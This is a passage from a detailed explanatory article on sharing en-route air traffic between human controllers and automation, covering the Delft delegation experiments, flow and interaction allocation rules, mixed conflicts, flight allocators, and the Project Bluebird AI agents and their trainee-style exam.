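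Controller 4 had delegated nearly all flights, but about an hour into the run started redirecting some by hand as a "test of the automation". They also claimed to be comfortable with just monitoring a fully automated scenario. De Rooij suggests the test may have been a sign of boredom, which would fit the complaints of dull work in NASA's simulations.

The controllers probably ignored the suggestions partly because the rules behind them took no account of other traffic. They ranked the traffic directly around a flight among their most important reasons for delegating or keeping it. They were reluctant to delegate one flight among several manual ones because it would add too much uncertainty. The type of flight also mattered. A Beluga, a large Airbus cargo aircraft, crossed the airspace slowly at a constant level, so a rule based on level changes would have classed it as easy. But one controller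 kept it all the way across because it was flying close to the lower airspace, which Maastricht does not control, and might have got in the way of traffic there.

Hunger and Theis (2025), in *Importance of Delegation and Redelegation in Human-Autonomy-Teamed Air Traffic Control*, conclude from the 2021 results that general allocation rules are hard to apply because controllers use individual strategies. Strategies also differed in a 1994 study in France, where, as de Rooij notes, some controllers gave every other aircraft to the automation while others decided based on their own workload.

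But the Delft controllers also had much in common. They left 70 percent of the flights with no overall level change to the automation for at least 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent of the flights that had to change level. Some thought 5,000 feet would be a better threshold than 2,000 for separating basic from complex flights, but their choices did not reflect this, because any level change made them more likely to take control.

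Controllers 1 and 3 were exceptions, keeping a larger share of the flights with small level changes than of those with large ones. Controller 1's labels had suggested doing this, so even suggestions that a controller mostly ignores may have some influence. But only one person worked with each rule, so this could equally be a personal habit.

Better suggestions may not be enough to change controllers' behaviour. In a later master's thesis at Delft, *Developing a complexity-based flight allocator for a shared human-automation air traffic control*, Verkade built an algorithm that counts how many other flights each new arrival is likely to interact with. It also tries to limit mixed conflicts and gives both the human and the automation a minimum share of the traffic. The automation could now send aircraft directly to their exit points. Two professional controllers tried the system and could again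 change the allocation. They moved a substantial number of flights and had little trust in either the algorithm or the automation. Two people are too few to settle the matter, but the result makes it less likely that the first six would have followed suggestions based on better rules.

### Half of the clearances in a quarter of the time

Across all six runs, flights were under manual control for 23 percent of flight time, but controllers issued 51 percent of all clearances. Manually controlled aircraft therefore received about three and a half times as many clearances per minute of flight as delegated ones.

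The controllers often took a flight, gave it a clearance and delegated it again, especially when it could benefit from a direct route. In the example sector, a controller could take C while it climbs past A, send it directly to its exit point and delegate it for the rest of the crossing. Each of the six runs had 104 flights, and in 235 of the resulting 624 cases the controller never took the flight. In another 116, the controller had it for a minute or less.

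Hunger and Theis found a similar preference in a workshop with seven German and Austrian controllers in autumn 2024. Six said that, once they had resolved its conflict, they would delegate a flight that was only passing through the sector. Only one would delegate because of overload. In the Delft experiment, too, only two of the six controllers said workload influenced which flights they delegated. In the French SAINTEX experiments, by contrast, delegation was meant to relieve an overloaded controller.

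Controllers issued so many clearances manually partly because the automation could not give turns or direct routes. They issued only 30 percent of the clearances that changed a level. They said they would have delegated more if the automation had been able to give direct routes. Personal style also affected the number. Controller 5 sent more than 50 flights on direct routes, while controller 3 sent hardly any.

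The controllers rated their workload from 0 to 100 every three minutes. The ratings did not correlate significantly with the share of flights under automation. Controller 5's ratings stayed between 15 and 24, while those of controllers 3 and 4 varied considerably. De Rooij suggests that the number of clearances explains the lack of correlation. A controller who briefly takes each flight to clear it still does much of the work, even if the screen shows mostly blue aircraft at any given moment.

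Afterwards, the controllers generally felt that the automation had reduced their workload. Their impression does not contradict the ratings, but it is hard to verify because nobody worked the same traffic without automation. Workload was low because the controllers had no radio to attend to and the traffic was close to normal, even though the automation was doing part of the job. Any reduction would have been easier to measure with traffic that overloaded an unaided controller, as in the French experiments.

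Controllers' ability to take manual control of a flight for less than a minute also depended on the simulator delivering datalink messages instantly and aircraft obeying immediately. A real CPDLC reply can take a minute or two, and a cautious controller might wait for the pilots to accept a clearance before returning the flight to automation. The manual share of flight time would then rise, and the controller would have to remember several unfinished handovers.

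### A split by sector, or everything automated

After the run, the researchers asked each controller about all the allocation rules, including those the controller had not tried. The answers about sectors and those about full automation support different conclusions.

Three of the six controllers rejected dividing the traffic by sector. They said the decision to delegate a flight should depend on the situation, not on where the flight is. Two others, including controller 3, saw some use in a division by sector when one sector was busier or needed more concentration. The sixth did not comment. In the summary of his thesis, de Rooij writes that the majority rejected allocation by sector, but the detailed results show that only half did.

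Five of the six controllers spoke favourably of automating everything, provided the automation worked well and the supervising controller could take over at any moment. The sixth objected that some flights will always need a human because they climb or descend, or pass through crowded areas.

The two answers are compatible. Under the sector rule, one person was responsible for both sectors and had to follow traffic across a border between automated and manual control. Flights near that border could easily end up in mixed conflicts. If the automation controls both sectors, the controller's area has no such border, and no mixed conflicts occur until the controller takes a flight back. The objections to a split are therefore poor evidence against handing over a whole sector, particularly when a different controller would be in charge of the neighbouring sector.

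The support for full automation is not strong evidence in its favour either. None of the six controllers left all the traffic to the automation for the whole run, and controller 6, whose labels suggested doing so, kept control for 23 percent of flight time. The support also depended on the automation working well, and achieving that is most of the difficulty. According to the 2021 paper's abstract, the controllers preferred "a highly automated sector", but this describes how much they delegated, not a wish to give up the whole sector.

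The six also agreed that controllers should handle complex climbing and descending flights themselves, possibly with support tools. This is hard to reconcile with automating everything, unless they saw full automation as a starting point from which they could take flights back. In practice, they did something in between. The automation controlled flights with level changes of more than 2,000 feet for 65 to 83 percent of the time, depending on the controller. But such a flight may fly level for most of its time in the sector, and the controllers often delegated flights once they had almost reached their exit level and were clear of conflicts.

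Four controllers praised the rule that every flight started green, because it let them decide what to delegate and when, for example after a turn or a climb. One wanted the system always to propose overflights for automation, and another disliked the rule. *Flight-Based Control Allocation* nevertheless concludes that most participants welcomed an automated allocator. They may well have welcomed one they could overrule, but they made little use of the allocator in the experiment.

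### "A sea of blue aircraft"

All six controllers said they paid less or much less attention to the blue flights and treated them like flights they had already transferred to another sector, although they knew they were still responsible for them. Delegation is supposed to reduce workload in this way, but paying less attention is dangerous when the controller also has to spot every mixed conflict.

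In one run, the short-term conflict alert (STCA) sounded for a conflict between a manual and an automated flight. The alarm surprised the controller, who said he had not seen the automated aircraft because it was emerging from "a sea of blue aircraft". The researchers had not planned this event, which De Rooij calls a "gray swan", the psychologist Christopher Wickens's term for something that people know can happen but do not expect when it does.

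It was the only short-term mixed conflict in nine hours of simulated control, and the controllers avoided all the others in good time. One event is too few to estimate how often this would happen in a real sector, but it shows how the arrangement can fail. The automation worked as designed in not acting, because the rules made the controller responsible, but the controller wasn't watching. In the example sector, the same thing could happen if the controller cleared C to climb without checking A, which had been blue for ten minutes.

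The colours may have contributed. Blue normally means to a Maastricht controller that a colleague is looking after the flight, and a colleague would help to resolve a conflict or at least mention it, but the automation did neither. It already checked delegated flights for conflicts with each other eight minutes ahead. An obvious improvement would be to check mixed pairs in the same way and warn the controller well before STCA does.

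*Flight-Based Control Allocation* goes further and recommends giving the automation authority to resolve mixed conflicts. The authors recognise that the human and the automation might then keep reacting to each other's moves. They would reduce this risk by having the same side control flights that are likely to interact.

### Trust in automation that could not fail

Before the experiment, most of the controllers said they trusted automation in general. After ten minutes of training, they had very little trust in this system. By the end of the run they had regained most of their trust, mainly because they had seen the automation perform well. Most found the system somewhat useful.

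The controllers' main complaint was that the automation did not show what it would do next. All six wanted to see where an aircraft would start and finish a climb or descent. Several took flights back shortly before the expected descent to make sure the aircraft did not go down unexpectedly. Yet they reported that the automation's actions had not surprised them. Some of the manual control was therefore only a precaution, and a simple marker on the screen might have made it unnecessary. Only controller 4 regarded the arrangement as teamwork.

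The researchers had programmed the automation to be "perfect", so this trust is weak evidence of how controllers would respond to a system that sometimes fails. They also left out wind, emergencies and requests from pilots. Every aircraft flew at the same constant indicated airspeed, and two controllers found the aircraft's behaviour unrealistic, particularly the climb rates. These simplifications made it easier for the automation to predict where a flight would be and for the controllers to leave that flight alone. In real traffic, a flight that looks safe to delegate may need attention a few minutes later because of a storm or a slow climb.

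Letting controllers choose which flights to delegate helped show what they want, but it made the rules impossible to compare. Each controller saw only one rule and mostly did not follow it, so differences in workload or performance could have come from the rule, the person or their choices. De Rooij therefore ran a later experiment in which fourteen controllers each worked under two rules and could not reassign any flights.

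## The second Delft experiment: two rules for choosing the flights

In de Rooij's later experiment, software assigned every flight before the run began, and each controller worked the same traffic twice, once under each of two rules. One rule sorted flights by the kind of journey they were making. The other kept flights together if they were likely to get in each other's way. To apply the second rule, the Delft researchers first had to find out which flights controllers think are in each other's way.

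### What makes a single flight difficult

Most measures of complexity in air traffic control describe a whole sector, because centres use them to predict how much traffic it can handle. They are little help in sorting individual flights, since even a crowded sector may contain an aircraft with no others near its level. In *Contributing Factors to Flight-Centric Complexity in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, De Rooij, Stienstra and colleagues (2023) therefore asked fifteen Maastricht controllers, five from each of three sector groups, about one flight at a time. Each controller saw a still radar picture of a familiar sector with 15, 22 or 26 flights, plus one added by the researchers. The controller marked the flights that mattered for guiding the added flight to its exit, then rated the added flight's complexity from 0 to 100. Each controller did this 36 times, with the same background traffic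 but a different position or exit for the added flight.

The five controllers in each group agreed unanimously on 84 to 88 percent of the background flights, largely because most of those flights were plainly irrelevant. Of the 2,268 combinations of an added flight and a background flight across the three groups, nobody marked the background flight in 1,860. At least one controller marked it in the other 408, but all five did in only 89. Controllers thus agree much more on which flights to ignore than on which ones matter. Some of the disagreement may come from the briefing. Several controllers marked every flight that would come too close if nobody acted, while others left out conflicts with an obvious solution, such as letting an aircraft descend to its exit level.

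Two features best predicted the unanimous choices: how close the two aircraft would come horizontally, and whether their altitudes overlapped, meaning that both might be at the same level at some point. Altitude filters out some flights first, because two aircraft whose levels never overlap cannot conflict unless one departs from its plan. Controllers marked such a flight only 17 times out of 4,492. Distance then separates the remaining flights. Controllers could use VERA, a Maastricht tool that predicts the closest distance between two flights. When it showed less than 10 miles, they then marked the flight 92 percent of the time. Even a flight that will pass 8 miles away may block the turn a controller wants to use for another conflict.

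A machine-learning model using these and other features found 79 of the 89 flights that all five controllers had marked, and wrongly picked 8 of the 1,860 that all five had ignored. The researchers had left out the disputed flights, which made the task easier. Ratings were much harder to predict, and a second model explained only 16 percent of their variation, although controllers tended to give higher ratings when they had marked more flights. A technical fault erased most of the answers about which flights the controllers would delegate, so the study could not set a threshold between basic and non-basic flights.

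De Rooij concludes that an allocation rule may not need tuning to each controller. The evidence supports this more strongly for flights with no interactions than for the disputed ones. The study was more useful for comparing pairs of flights than for grading individual flights, and a rule that decides which flights belong together only needs to compare pairs.

### Half the flights, three-quarters of the pairs

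A sector with N flights has N(N − 1)/2 pairs of flights. If the automation controls m of the flights, m(N − m) of the pairs are mixed, meaning that the automation controls one flight and the human controller controls the other. The table shows the number of mixed pairs for a sector with 30 flights and 435 pairs.

| Automated flights | Both automated | Mixed | Both human | Mixed or both human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
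| 0 | 0 | 0 | 435 | 100% |
| 6 | 15 | 144 | 276 | 97% |
| 15 | 105 | 225 | 105 | 76% |
| 22 | 231 | 176 | 28 | 47% |
| 30 | 435 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

An equal split creates the most mixed pairs, 225. A controller who has to solve every mixed conflict, as in both Delft experiments, is still responsible for 330 pairs after giving away half the flights. To get rid of half the pairs, the controller would have to give away 22 of the 30 flights.

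Most pairs never become conflicts, because most aircraft in a sector never come near each other. In the rating study, controllers marked only one background flight in ten. A mixed pair 100 miles apart requires no effort from anyone. The count is still a useful baseline, because if a centre split the 30 flights at random, about half of the conflicts would be mixed, the same share as among all pairs (225 out of 435).

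The count also can't show whether one rule is better than another, because any rule that automates 15 of the 30 flights creates 225 mixed pairs. The rule only changes which pairs are mixed. Suppose the traffic contains ten conflicts, all between a climbing aircraft and a level one. If the automation gets the level flights and the controller gets the climbing ones, all ten conflicts are mixed. None are mixed under a rule that divides the flights in the same numbers but keeps the two aircraft in each conflict together.

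### Two ways to split 88 flights

De Rooij wrote his two rules for Maastricht's Brussels sectors, which are small and dense. The traffic sample covered 25 minutes on the evening of Saturday 2 September 2023 and contained 88 flights. He aimed to split the flights about evenly between the controller and the automation, because there was no research on the best share.

The flow rule first assigns overflights to the automation. Only 12 of the 88 flights, or 14 percent, had no planned level change. Counting every flight that changed level by less than 5,000 feet as an overflight raised the number to 32, or 36 percent. To reach his target, de Rooij added all arrivals and departures at Amsterdam, which brought the share to 51 percent. Amsterdam traffic is fairly predictable because it follows well-defined streams, but it also climbs and descends, so few people would call these flights basic. The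 rule's advantage is that it needs only the flight plan, so software can allocate each flight as it approaches, regardless of other traffic.

The interaction rule takes more work:

1. A fast simulation takes every flight through the sector without resolving any conflicts. Each aircraft climbs as early as possible and descends as late as possible.
2. The simulation covers two routes for each flight. One is the planned route. The other goes directly to the exit as soon as this is possible without cutting through a neighbouring sector. Controllers give such shortcuts when they can, but not always.
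3. Software checks every pair of flights along these paths with the method used for STCA, but with wider limits: 10 miles instead of 5, and eight minutes ahead instead of two.
4. If a pair falls within those limits at any point, both flights go to the same side. The software divides the flights so that each side gets about half.

In the example sector, the flow rule would split A and C between the controller and the automation, as delegation by stream does, while the interaction rule would keep them together. B and D don't interact with any other flight, so either the controller or the automation could handle them. The automation might even get D, which has to descend 12,000 feet.

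The interaction rule determines which flights belong together, but not which are easy. It would be met equally well if the automation took A and C and the controller took the rest. A centre that used the rule would need either automation that can handle any group or a further test to decide which groups to hand over.

### The same traffic twice

Fourteen Maastricht controllers took part, all licensed for the Brussels sectors, with 6 to 33 years of experience. After ten minutes of training, each worked the 25 minutes of traffic under both rules. Half started with one rule and half with the other. All the Brussels sectors were combined into one, with 25 to 35 flights at a time. Maastricht normally allows one controller up to 20 flights in this configuration, or 24 at peak moments. There was no radio or wind, and pilots carried out every datalink clearance after ten seconds.

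Unlike in the first experiment, the automation could send aircraft directly towards their exits and transfer them to the next sector. It still resolved conflicts only by changing levels and left every mixed conflict to the controller. But it now flagged these conflicts in VERA up to eight minutes ahead, six minutes before STCA would sound. Controllers could not take a flight back, so they could resolve a mixed conflict only by moving their own aircraft.

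In the last five minutes, several flights from London came in close together. Each had to climb more than 5,000 feet, so the flow rule left them all to the controllers. The controllers' share of the traffic rose to 63 percent, compared with 46 percent under the interaction rule. De Rooij therefore bases most of his comparisons on the first 20 minutes.

| | Flow rule | Interaction rule |
|---|---|---|
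| Share of flights under human control | 48% | 45% |
| STCA alarms in all 14 runs | 8 | 0 |
| Clearances by the controller, per run | 61 | 67 |
| Level clearances by the controller, per run | 33 | 41 |
| Clearances by the automation, per run | 53 | 48 |
| Controllers who disliked the rule a great deal | 5 | 0 |

### Eight alarms and a missing letter of agreement

The eight alarms came from eight different controllers, and most had the same cause. Under a letter of agreement, arrivals for Amsterdam must be at 25,000 feet 10 miles before DENUT, a point near the Dutch border. The designers had not given the automation this rule, so it brought the arrivals down as late as possible and had them reach 25,000 feet at DENUT. An aircraft flying at 450 knots and descending 2,000 feet a minute would be about 2,700 feet too high 10 miles before DENUT. There the arrivals came into conflict with a westbound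 flight under human control, which would not happen in today's operation. The six controllers who had no alarm had steered their own flights around the area beforehand.

Under the interaction rule, the controllers handled the Amsterdam arrivals themselves, and they knew the letter. This was only partly luck, because the simulation behind the rule also assumed late descents, so it should have identified the conflict with the westbound flight and kept the two aircraft in the same group. An interaction rule can make up for a flaw in the automation, as long as the simulation has the same flaw.

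The result is still weak evidence of how the two rules would compare with better automation. A flow rule relies on procedures that keep streams of traffic apart, so it is affected most when the automation doesn't follow them. Because everyone worked the same traffic, the eight alarms are also not independent and mainly show how fourteen people dealt with one badly planned descent. De Rooij accepts that the flow rule might do better if both sides followed the letters of agreement, but he still prefers the interaction rule because such procedures do not prevent every interaction.

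### What the controllers checked and where they looked

Controllers checked about 18 pairs of flights with VERA in each run under either rule. Most of these pairs were mixed under the flow rule, whereas under the interaction rule the checks were divided more evenly between mixed pairs and pairs that the controller handled alone. This difference was statistically significant and is the most direct evidence that the interaction rule worked as intended, although the Amsterdam arrivals probably contributed to the shift.

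An eye tracker recorded where the controllers looked. De Rooij measured the overlap between the areas that attracted the most attention and the areas that held the most traffic, dividing the area they shared by the total area they covered. Under the interaction rule, attention overlapped clearly more with the human-controlled traffic than with the automated traffic. Under the flow rule, the difference was much smaller and at times reversed. Aircraft symbols were often too close together to tell which one a controller was looking at, so de Rooij does not claim that controllers looked at automated flights less often. Doing so would free up attention but leave them less prepared for the mixed conflicts that remained.

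It is doubtful whether the interaction rule reduced workload. Workload ratings differed significantly only in the last five minutes, when controllers had more flights under the flow rule, and the whole difference came from the group that had worked with the flow rule first. Controllers also gave more level clearances under the interaction rule. De Rooij suspects that these routine clearances hardly add to workload, while dealing with unfamiliar automation does.

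The choice of rule made almost no difference to the total distance flown, which was about 13,400 miles. Under the interaction rule, it was an average of 4 miles shorter for nine controllers and 3 miles longer for the other five. Whether a human or the automation controlled a flight made more difference. About half of the flights switched between human and automated control when the rule changed. Counting each flight once per controller, 109 of these flew at least half a mile further under human control and 18 flew a shorter distance. In one example, the automation turned an aircraft towards its exit earlier than most controllers did. Among the flights that humans controlled under both rules, 36 had a shorter route under the interaction rule and 15 under the flow rule, which suggests that automated traffic got in the controllers' way less often under the interaction rule.

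Nine of the fourteen controllers preferred the interaction rule, two preferred the flow rule and three had no preference. Most saw no difference in safety between the rules, despite the alarms. Several explained that traffic is either safe or not, and that under both rules the automation had given clearances that would be unsafe by current standards. One controller greatly trusted the automation to handle its own flights but felt that "my green flights were often ignored by the computer".

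When asked how they would design a rule, only three controllers suggested keeping interacting flights together. Six proposed limits on level changes, ranging from zero to 2,000 feet, which were stricter versions of the flow rule that the controllers had mostly liked less. One controller would never delegate flights that leave through the bottom of the sector, which included the Amsterdam arrivals, because such flights often have strict exit conditions and need coordination with the controller below. Neither rule included this condition.

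### Allocating flights as they arrive

De Rooij could group the flights well because he had all 25 minutes of traffic in advance. A control centre has to allocate flights before it knows exactly how later ones will behave, and every new clearance changes the predictions. In January 2026, Verkade presented an allocator he had built to work under these conditions.

The allocator acts one minute before a flight enters the sector. It counts the other flights that the new flight is likely to interact with, both on its planned route and on a direct route to the exit, and uses the lower number. With the standard settings, a flight with five or more interactions counts as complex and provisionally goes to the human. The allocator then checks whether either side, human or automation, has less than 25 percent of the flights in the sector. If so, that side gets the new flight. Otherwise, the flight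 keeps its provisional assignment unless the other side controls more than 70 percent of the interacting flights, in which case it goes to that side.

After 51 simulations without a human controller, Verkade chose two versions to test with people. The simple version used only the number of interactions. The grouping version used all three steps and lowered the 70 percent limit to 50 percent, which should have reduced the number of mixed interactions, but in the simulation it led to more of them than the simple version. In the grouping version, 18 of the 70 flights had exactly half of their interacting traffic on each side, so neither choice was better. The simple version had only 8 such cases.

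An allocator that never revises its decisions can easily end up in this position. Suppose it gives one flight to the human and another to the automation because the two don't interact. Ten minutes later, a third flight arrives that will interact with both. Whichever side gets it, one of the interactions will be mixed. If de Rooij's method had all three flight plans in advance, it would have put the flights on the same side.

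With the simple version, one of Verkade's two controllers moved 36 of the 70 flights and the other moved 47. With the grouping version, they moved 19 of 64 and 33 of 70. Not every change was a disagreement, because both controllers liked to solve the difficult part of a flight and then give the flight to the automation. But one controller took back 12 of the 37 flights that the simple version had given to the automation, all within 80 seconds, which looks like disagreement.

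Handing over finished flights also disrupted the grouping version. As controllers gave flights away, their share fell below the 25 percent minimum, so the allocator sent them the next arrivals, however easy. One controller received 15 percent of all flights this way. The controller could then hand over the easy ones, and in effect became the allocator. Verkade suggests measuring the minimum by the work flights require instead of their number.

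Both controllers wanted the allocator to account for how difficult an interaction is and what the automation can do about it. The automation could not turn aircraft to resolve a conflict, but the allocator gave it flights without checking whether a level change would be enough. Verkade recommends that the allocator first check whether the automation can find a solution, and give the flight to the human if it can't. This check would then be a scope condition, applied before any count of interactions.

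### Allocation among human controllers

Researchers at the German Aerospace Center face a similar problem in flight-centric control, where several controllers share one large airspace. *A Roadmap for Transforming Traditional ATCO Teams into Collaborative Human-Machine Teams* (Finck, 2024) describes an "allocation centre" that could assign flights by traffic stream, workload or conflict. *Design & Validation of a Flight Centric Workload Model* (Finck, Névir and Kluenker, 2022) develops the workload method. It estimates each controller's load from the number of tasks and the average time each takes, such as 17 seconds for a level change and 25 seconds for a new heading. The next flight then goes to the controller with the lowest load.

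Another German study, which Verkade summarises, combined several tests. The software checked first whether a flight belonged to a cluster of aircraft, then whether it belonged to a stream, and finally whether it would conflict with another flight. It gave the flight to whoever already controlled the cluster, the stream or the other aircraft. If none of the tests applied, the flight went to the controller with the fewest aircraft. Allocating flights by stream and cluster seemed able to reduce workload, but the combination did not have the expected effect, and the sample was small.

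Delegating a stream can serve the same purpose as the interaction rule if the aircraft in it mostly affect each other, for instance when one is catching up with another on the same route. It does not work where streams cross, as when the westbound flight crossed the Amsterdam arrivals.

For a team of one human and one machine, Finck proposes that the machine initially monitor only level flights without conflicts, while the human keeps the conflicts and the complex climbs and descents. This avoids mixed conflicts at the moment of allocation, but it may not reduce the controller's workload much. If "level" means level for the whole crossing, at most 14 percent of the flights in the Brussels sample would qualify, before excluding any with conflicts.

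### Who solves a mixed conflict

No allocation rule prevents every mixed conflict. The Delft experiments left them all to the controller, a rule that is easy to remember but can produce poor solutions. When an automated aircraft was about to descend anyway, starting the descent a little earlier might have solved the conflict, but the controllers had to move their own flights instead, and they wanted a way to "nudge" the automation.

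De Rooij suggests that the automation should solve a mixed conflict when the solution is straightforward, for example when the automation's aircraft still has to climb or descend and the controller's aircraft is already at its exit level. Controllers should also be able to claim a conflict or ask the automation to solve it.

The German Aerospace Center uses a different test, the Less Impacted Flight Algorithm. It compares how a maneuver would affect each aircraft, including its fuel, distance and time, and picks the one it would affect less. Whoever controls that aircraft has to solve the conflict, and the display marks this person as responsible. Everyone else involved only observes. In the version Finck and colleagues describe, the software looks for conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead, which leaves time to assign the task and try out solutions.

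The table shows how the three rules apply to the conflict between A, which is level, and C, which is climbing, if stopping C's climb is the more efficient solution.

| Rule | Human controls C, automation controls A | Human controls A, automation controls C |
|---|---|---|
| Controller solves every mixed conflict | controller stops C | controller moves A |
| Less affected flight moves | controller stops C | automation stops C |
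| Automation acts if it has a simple solution | controller stops C | automation stops C |

The last two rules agree here, but would not always. Suppose the automation could easily hold its aircraft at a lower level for ten minutes, while the controller's aircraft would need only a slight turn. The German rule would give the task to the controller, and de Rooij's suggestion would give it to the automation. His suggestion would mean less work for the controller, but the German rule should save more fuel. Controllers may also find the German rule harder to predict because it depends on a calculation they cannot do mentally, so the mark on the display matters as much as the calculation.

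Verkade's experiment shows what can happen without such a mark. The instructions made the controller responsible for mixed conflicts, although the automation could resolve some of them by changing levels. In one run, a controller had already taken charge of an arriving aircraft and cleared it to descend. Because of a design error, the allocator then gave the aircraft to the automation, which turned it directly towards its exit and into the path of another aircraft that was climbing under the controller's command. STCA sounded, but neither the controller nor the automation acted. The two aircraft passed less than a mile apart at the same level. Levelling off either aircraft would have prevented this.

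Verkade thinks the controller may have been waiting to see what the automation would do. People are probably more willing to wait in a simulator than when real passengers are aboard. But nothing on the screen showed that the automation had no solution. One of de Rooij's participants had asked for colours in the VERA window to show who must solve each mixed conflict.

### When a flight becomes easier or harder

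In de Rooij's second experiment, each flight stayed with either the controller or the automation for its whole time in the sector. But a flight's difficulty can change within minutes. Once C has passed A and levelled off at 37,000 feet, the two no longer interact, and the controller could give both to the automation. De Rooij suggests re-allocating flights when their complexity crosses a threshold. This could matter most in large sectors, where aircraft spend more of their time cruising. It would also match what controllers did in the first Delft experiment, where they often delegated flights after the difficult part was over.

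Verkade's allocator left such changes to the controller. It recalculated every ten seconds and showed a star beside the call sign of any flight that now seemed better suited to the other side. The controller could act on the star or ignore it. Moving flights automatically looks risky, because the allocator caused trouble when it took flights from controllers who were already working on them. One of the two controllers said that the system should never do this without permission.

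Designers could use two thresholds to keep a flight from switching back and forth around a single one. For example, a flight could be offered to the automation when its interactions fall to two, and its return suggested only when they reach five. Designers would also have to check the whole group before moving one member. Moving C to the automation while it was still climbing towards A would create the mixed conflict that the original allocation had avoided.

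Receiving a flight from the automation is harder for a controller than handing one over. A controller who hands over a flight after solving its conflicts has finished with it and can choose when to let it go. A flight moves to the controller because it has become harder to handle, and this may happen just as the controller's own flights are becoming harder too. Bad weather, for instance, could push many flights over the threshold at once.

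## Project Bluebird: an AI agent in charge of a whole sector

Researchers on Project Bluebird in Britain put an AI agent in charge of every flight in a simulated sector, whereas the Delft researchers divided a sector's flights between a controller and the automation. The partners are NATS, which runs air traffic control in most of the country's airspace; the Alan Turing Institute, a research institute for data science and AI; and the University of Exeter. According to NATS's *Project Bluebird*, more than 40 experts work on the project, with funding from NATS and the government's research funding body.

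NATS originally aimed to produce the first AI system to control a section of airspace in live trials. The team knows that regulators would take a very long time to approve such a system. The Turing Institute told Karp and Iannotta, for an *Aerospace America* article written before Easter 2025, that the idea is to find out how far an independent AI controller can get and then turn to more realistic uses. Marc Thomas, who leads NATS's work on the simulated airspace, expects the medium-term use to be decision support. He also hopes that an ambitious goal will get regulators to start thinking about higher levels of automation.

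Giving the agent all the traffic has practical advantages for research. There are no mixed conflicts inside the sector, so any mistake there is the agent's own, and NATS already has an exam for people who control a whole sector. But the results apply only partly to decision support. An agent that proposes clearances for a controller to check creates the serial work that de Rooij warns about, and testing the agent alone can't measure how long the checking takes.

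### A copy of London's airspace

The agents work in a digital twin, a computer model that reproduces a real system from its data. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes a twin of the airspace that the London Area Control Centre manages. The airspace has 32 basic sectors, which the centre combines into 5 to 15 larger ones depending on traffic. The twin draws on records of more than 20 million flights since 2016, including radar positions about every six seconds, flight plans, controllers' clearances and the agreements on how flights pass between sectors.

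A researcher picks one or more sectors to simulate. Aircraft elsewhere follow their recorded tracks. When an aircraft enters a simulated sector, the twin starts calculating its movements, so the aircraft can respond to the agent's clearances.

The calculation has a random element. EUROCONTROL's standard performance model, BADA, produces a single climb or descent profile for each type of aircraft under given conditions. The Bluebird team replaced BADA's values for speed, thrust and drag with values drawn from a statistical model of past flights, so the same aircraft may climb quickly in one run and slowly in the next, within physical limits. The agent receives a wind forecast but not the actual wind, and simulated pilots can respond late. In NASA's 2010 simulation, nearly all the problems began with prediction errors, so an agent trained only with perfect predictions would be poorly prepared.

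The twin can also produce a single most likely path. Pepper and colleagues tested this on a week of real traffic from July 2019. For descending Boeing 737-800s, the average errors were 17 knots in airspeed, compared with 23 for BADA, and 566 feet per minute in descent rate, compared with 1,009. This is a large improvement, but an error of 566 feet per minute that lasted two minutes would still put an aircraft more than 1,000 feet from its predicted height. The model also treats all aircraft of one type alike, and it can't yet use an aircraft's own radar track to correct its prediction for that flight.

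The team checked the random paths by comparing how long simulated and real 737-800s took to complete their descents. The two distributions differed by about 32 seconds on one statistical measure. No regulator has set a limit for such differences, so it is hard to say whether this is good enough. In *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) set out the evidence needed to show that the twin is accurate enough for its intended uses, but they do not yet claim to have shown this.

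An agent reads the traffic situation and sends clearances through a software interface, so it doesn't have to speak or understand speech. The agent can assign a heading, a direct route, a level, a speed or a rate of climb, tell an aircraft to be level by a certain point, and transfer it to the next sector.

### Four ways to choose a clearance

The team had developed five agents by January 2026. Four of them differ in how they would approach the conflict in the example sector between A, level at 35,000 feet, and C, climbing through that level.

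Hawk follows rules that its developers derived from interviews with controllers, training material and instructors' comments. One set of rules keeps aircraft apart, and another is meant to shorten their routes and bring them to their cruising levels sooner. Hawk does not plan beyond the next clearance. It might turn aircraft A and C onto headings that keep them apart while C climbs, and later send both back to their routes.

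Falcon plans each aircraft's whole crossing as a series of points and levels, which an optimisation algorithm adjusts in search of safe, efficient paths that meet the exit conditions. When C enters, Falcon identifies the aircraft that restrict its path, then those that restrict theirs, and plans for the whole group together. De Rooij's interaction rule also had to account for such chains of flights, because splitting a chain creates mixed conflicts. A single agent with all the traffic avoids mixed conflicts, but a long chain takes more computing time.

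Mallard is for a future airspace in which aircraft follow satellite-guided routes with a parallel lane on each side. Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, describe how it works:

1. Mallard gives every aircraft the most efficient plan, ignoring other traffic.
2. It simulates the sector up to an hour ahead and picks the earliest conflict.
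3. It tries solutions from a ranked list, such as a change of lane, a descent or a climb.
4. After each attempt it simulates the whole sector again, because moving A may create a conflict with another aircraft. If so, it tries to solve that conflict too, up to a limit of three changes in a row, before going back and trying something else.

Mallard's design requires a plan to stay safe if the wind changes, if pilots respond late, or if radio contact fails and every aircraft continues on its last clearance for 15 minutes. Mallard would therefore have to clear aircraft C only to 34,000 feet at first, rather than clear it to 37,000 and plan to stop it at 34,000 later. By January 2026, its developers had tried Mallard on a few simple training scenarios.

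The fourth agent learns by trial and error. Carvell, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control*, trained it to choose small changes of heading or level, with a penalty for giving too many instructions. Separate software then combines a burst of small changes into one clearance, so pilots hear "turn left 30 degrees" instead of three separate instructions to turn left 10 degrees. The experiments used an artificial sector with either two aircraft at the same level or one aircraft climbing or descending, so they do not yet show whether the agent can control a sector full of traffic.

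### The trainees' exam

To judge the agents, the team adapted the first course that NATS gives trainee controllers. The course lasts five months and includes about 30 practice exercises in Medway, a fictional sector. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues call their version Machine Basic Training in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026). Developers can run their agents through the practice exercises as often as they like, but the exam exercises stay hidden until the test, as they do for trainees.

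An agent controls all the traffic in three 30-minute exam exercises. An instructor watches and grades four skills: safety, controlling, planning and coordination. A certified assessor then reads all the reports and marks each skill satisfactory or unsatisfactory. The agent must be satisfactory in all four to pass. There is no fixed error limit. One small slip is unlikely to fail a candidate, but a repeated weakness may.

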